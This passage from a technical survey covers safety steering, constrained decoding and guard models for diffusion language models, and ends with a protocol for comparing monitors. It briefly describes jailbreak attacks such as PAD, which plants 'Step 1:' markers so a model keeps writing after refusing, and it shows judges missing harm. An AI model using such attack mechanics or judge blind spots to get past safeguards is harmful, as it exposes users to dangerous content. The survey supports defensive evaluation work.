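- SAD steers only in an early window, usually the first quarter of the steps, because longer steering damaged the text without making it safer.
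- SAD applies the correction to the logarithms of the probabilities, which amounts to Q ∝ P · (P / U)^β. This keeps every probability positive, but it leaves "vinegar" at 13% instead of 10%.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park do not prove a bound on how far these estimates can make SAD deviate from the exact rule, and they state that SAD is not a safety certificate.

### Less toxic text, mixed results under attack

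They first had two models, LLaDA and an earlier masked diffusion model called MDLM, continue the openings of toxic texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection. Llama Guard 3 judged the continuations. The last three columns differ in where the stored unsafe texts came from.

| Model | Unsafe without SAD | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 38.4% | 32.6% | 32.8% | 33.4% |
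| LLaDA | 19.8% | 14.8% | 17.6% | 16.0% |

Even the best versions left 85% of MDLM's unsafe output and 75% of LLaDA's. SAD worked best when the stored texts came from the same collection as the test prompts, but an operator seldom has examples that match future requests so closely. Steering 64 of LLaDA's 256 steps slowed it by 18%, and steering 192 slowed it by 37%. The number of stored texts hardly affected the speed.

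The next table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, before and after adding SAD. The last column gives the share of responses to the unmodified prompts that contained a refusal.

| Model | Prompts as written | DIJA | PAD | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 4.6% → 4.2% | 59.5% → 57.4% | 45.6% → 29.6% | 87.4% → 6.6% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 5.2% → 3.2% | 64.3% → 62.8% | 43.6% → 29.0% | 83.0% → 6.0% |
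| Dream | 0.4% → 0.4% | 61.7% → 54.8% | 15.4% → 14.8% | 83.2% → 40.7% |

PAD is an attack that plants fixed markers such as "Step 1:" in the response, so the model keeps filling in steps even after refusing. SAD stopped about a third of these attacks on the two LLaDA models but did little against DIJA. On a second set of requests, DIJA's success against LLaDA-1.5 rose from 50.7% to 53.5% with SAD. The figures also somewhat overstate SAD's effectiveness, because they come from the settings that gave the lowest attack success in the test itself.

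Yusuf and colleagues attribute the fall in refusals to a change of style, in which the model discusses the topic harmlessly instead of refusing flatly. They say this is also why Llama Guard rated some of the steered models as less safe, since it tends to flag such discussion even when it is harmless. Results from the classifier used to measure attack success rates support this explanation, as they show no more harm in the responses to the unmodified prompts than before.

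But they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and they concede that they can't rule out a real loss of safety without human judges. Llama models wrote the stored texts for this test. If some of those texts contained refusals, SAD would have pushed the diffusion models away from refusing. With SAD, about nine in ten of LLaDA's responses neither contained a stock refusal nor counted as successful attacks. These responses could be helpful, evasive or nonsensical, so an operator should read a sample before deploying SAD.

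Automatic judges also miss harm. In one example, an attacker asked for a campaign against hiring disabled people. With SAD, Dream wrote about overcoming stereotypes but kept the aim of hiring more able-bodied candidates. Llama Guard rated the answer safe, but Yusuf and colleagues disagreed.

### SADDER: correcting fewer positions

SAD corrects every blank position, including those where nothing is wrong. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, present SADDER, which uses the model's activations to choose the positions. It computes

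s = (h − m) · v

Here h is the list of activations at a position, m is the midpoint between the average activations of harmful and safe responses, and v is the direction from the safe average to the harmful one. SADDER applies SAD's correction only at positions where s is positive, which means they are closer to the harmful average. A variant with a warm-up corrects every position in the first eight steps and only those where s is positive in the next eight.

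The table gives results for LLaDA on 600 unsafe prompts from each of two collections. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower usually means more fluent. The two perplexity figures come from harmless prompts, each run with the settings used for one of the collections.

| Method | Unsafe, RealToxicityPrompts | Unsafe, BeaverTails | Perplexity | Runs of the model per response |
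|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.6% | 38.6% | 17.5 and 17.5 | 32 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 27.1% | 30.0 and 47.1 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 29.9% | 18.4 and 27.8 | 32 |
| SADDER with warm-up | 31.2% | 24.4% | 44.3 and 44.1 | 32 |
| Best of eight responses | 19.0% | 18.6% | 19.5 and 19.5 | 256 |

SADDER damages harmless text less than SAD does, but it is not consistently safer. On Dream, SAD produced less unsafe text than either version of SADDER. The simplest method in the table, writing eight responses and keeping the one with the best score, halved the share of unsafe text with little loss of fluency. It needed eight times as much computation, plus a model to score the responses.

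In a test of PAD on Dream, SADDER made no real difference, while the warm-up version cut attack success from 51.7% to 42.7%. It also cut refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 55.5% to 17.9%, but the share of harmful responses to XSTest's harmful requests rose from zero to 6.9%. A large fall in refusals can therefore come with a loss of safety, which is a reason to be cautious about the milder explanation for SAD's figures.

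### Exact constraints across several positions

Some safety rules can be enforced without estimating harm. Token masking enforces them in an autoregressive model, but masking each position separately fails in a diffusion model. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a rule that allows only valid numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop may appear in either position, but a decoder that chooses each token independently can write "..".

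Their method works on all positions together. At each denoising step:

1. The model predicts probabilities for every position.
2. Starting from the last position and working back, the algorithm computes, for each state of the finite automaton, the chance that the remaining positions will complete a valid text.
3. It draws a token for every position, weighting each choice by that chance.
4. The decoder keeps some of the tokens and turns the rest back into blanks.

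Suppose "1" and "." each have a 50% chance at both positions. After "1", either character is valid, so the chance in step 2 is 100%. After ".", only "1" is valid, so the chance is 50%. The algorithm therefore starts with "1" two thirds of the time, and "11", "1." and ".1" each come up a third of the time, as they should.

The chance in step 2 plays the same role as expected future grammaticality, which is infeasible to compute for an autoregressive model. The chance is easy to compute here because the positions don't influence each other within a step. Every finished response obeys the rule, but the result is exact only for that step, so over a whole response the method can still favour some valid texts too much.

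Dang and Ermon tested this on function calls, where a model must write a correctly formatted command. Dream's accuracy on one test rose from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. Splitting the calculation into halves that a chip can process in parallel cut the added time from 114% to 4%.

An operator could use the method to restrict a diffusion model to approved packages or tool calls. An automaton with four states could also forbid any text that contains both "bleach" and "vinegar", assuming each word is a single token. That would prevent the dangerous combination in the SAD example, but it would also block warnings never to mix them. The method doesn't cover context-free grammars, so it can't enforce nesting of unlimited depth.

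### A diffusion model as a judge

A diffusion model can also judge text that another model has written. An ordinary guard model reads a response and predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) present in *Safety Reconstructed*, instead asks which of the two labels better explains the response:

score = log P(response | request, "unsafe") − log P(response | request, "safe")

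It hides 15% of the response's tokens, measures how well it can restore them under each label, and repeats this with three different sets of hidden tokens. A positive score indicates an unsafe response.

It averaged an F1 of 84.9 over six test sets, close to WildGuard's 84.8 and above Generative Qwen3Guard's 82.8. Its probabilities were more accurate than theirs. It flagged 12% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 23% for WildGuard and 20% for Qwen3Guard.

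Lek and colleagues also paired the same safe responses with safe requests and then with unsafe ones. When the requests were unsafe, the share of responses flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and 42 for Qwen3Guard, so LLaDA-Guard relies much less than Qwen3Guard on the shortcut of judging the request instead of the response. The increase was less than half a point for two other guards, which use separate instructions for judging requests and responses.

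LLaDA-Guard needs six passes through the model where an ordinary guard needs one, so it is better suited to checking finished text than to running at every step. The tests cover only English.

### Why separate papers can't settle the comparison

A brief literature search found no study that directly compares moderation of a diffusion model with moderation of an autoregressive one. Dang and Ermon come closest, comparing their constrained diffusion models with autoregressive models of similar size. But they measure the accuracy of function calls, and they took the autoregressive scores from a public leaderboard.

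Comparing figures from different papers can't reliably fill this gap, because the figures disagree even for unmodified models. Without steering, the share of LLaDA's outputs judged unsafe on RealToxicityPrompts was 19.8% in the SAD paper and 38.6% in the SADDER paper. Both papers used the same version of LLaDA and the same judge, but the first had the model write 256 tokens and the second 32. The difference of almost 19 points between the two unsafe shares is nearly four times the improvement SAD achieved. Published success rates for DIJA against unprotected LLaDA differ even more.

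The choice of judge can matter just as much. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues tested DiffuGuard, a defence that blanks and rewrites unsafe passages, against DIJA on Dream. One judge counted 33.3% of the attacks as successful, while another rated 84.0% of the same responses unsafe. The text had also become barely readable, with a perplexity of 537 instead of 11.4.

### Setting up a fair comparison

1. Choose two models of similar ability. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are a natural pair because Google DeepMind made one from the other. Test both on ordinary tasks and measure how often each gives harmful answers without any control.
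2. Write one policy and use one judge for both models. The judge should be unrelated to either model and to the monitors under test, which would rule out LLaDA-Guard if LLaDA is one of the models. People should check a sample of its verdicts without knowing which system wrote the text.
3. Give both models the same requests and the same maximum length. For attacks, match the attackers' time and budget instead of the prompts, since DIJA relies on blanks that an autoregressive model doesn't have.
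4. Run the controls in the table below, and set each one to stop the same share of harmless responses, such as 1%. Otherwise, the strictest monitor will look like the best.
5. Give every system the same amount of computation per response, including monitors, retries and discarded text.
6. Measure how much harmful text the user sees and what share of the computation the system spends before it halts. Also report missed responses, the wait for the first word and the quality of harmless answers.

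| Control | Autoregressive model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| No control | yes | yes |
| Check of the finished text | yes | yes |
| Monitor at the end of each block | yes, with the same block size | yes |
| Monitor at every token | yes | not possible |
| Steering or an alarm during denoising | not possible | yes |

The block monitor is the most useful for comparing the two models because the same classifier can read the same amount of text at the same points in both. If it does worse on the diffusion model, the difference must come from the text, not the timing of the checks. Comparing the block and token monitors on the autoregressive model then shows how much checking more often helps.

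The two kinds of model are hard to compare at equal computation because the result depends on how computation is measured. DiffusionGemma revises each block about 12 times, while an autoregressive model processes each position once, so counting arithmetic operations would favour the autoregressive model. Counting steps would favour DiffusionGemma, which is still faster for a single user because a chip can work on many positions in parallel. The fairest measure is probably chip time per response under a realistic load. If one system uses less chip time, the operator can use the difference to run a larger monitor or generate several candidate responses.

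To test halting rules, the operator can let every response finish, record the monitor's scores as it is written, and work out afterwards where each rule would have halted. The operator can then read the completed text to judge whether a halt was justified. This doesn't work for steering, because steering changes the text. The operator has to compare harm rates over many requests instead, and reliably telling a harm rate of 5% from one of 3% takes roughly 1,500 harmful requests per system.

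### An invented example

Suppose that an autoregressive model and a diffusion model would write the same 1,024-token answer, which turns harmful at token 301. The autoregressive model writes 50 tokens a second, and the diffusion model writes 1,500, in four blocks of 256 tokens with 12 denoising steps per block. The token monitor reacts after 30 harmful tokens, the block monitor catches the harm at the end of the second block, and an alarm during denoising goes off three steps into that block. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the calculation leaves out the monitors' own time and computation.

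| System | Harmful tokens shown | Share of computation before the halt | Time until the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, finished text | 0 | 100% | 20.5 seconds |
| Autoregressive, block monitor | 0 | 50% | 10.2 seconds |
| Autoregressive, token monitor, no buffer | 30 | 32% | 6.6 seconds |
| Autoregressive, token monitor, 40-token buffer | 0 | 32% | 6.6 seconds |
| Diffusion, finished text | 0 | 100% | 0.7 seconds |
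| Diffusion, block monitor | 0 | 50% | 0.3 seconds |
| Diffusion, alarm during denoising | 0 | 31% | 0.2 seconds |

The token monitor halts generation 30 tokens after the harm begins, and the alarm halts the diffusion model after 15 of its 48 steps. Tokens can't be converted into steps, because one step can change any position in the block. The two methods can instead be compared by the share of computation done before halting, which is almost the same here, at 32% for the token monitor and 31% for the diffusion model.

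The ranking also depends on where the harm begins. If it began at token 480, the token monitor would halt at token 509, almost exactly where the block monitor does. A test set therefore needs harm that starts at many points. Each missed response should be scored as using 100% of the computation and showing all of its harmful text, so that a monitor can't improve its average by catching only the easy cases.

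The diffusion model's speed may matter more than the choice of monitor, because the model can finish the whole answer before the autoregressive model fills a 40-token buffer.
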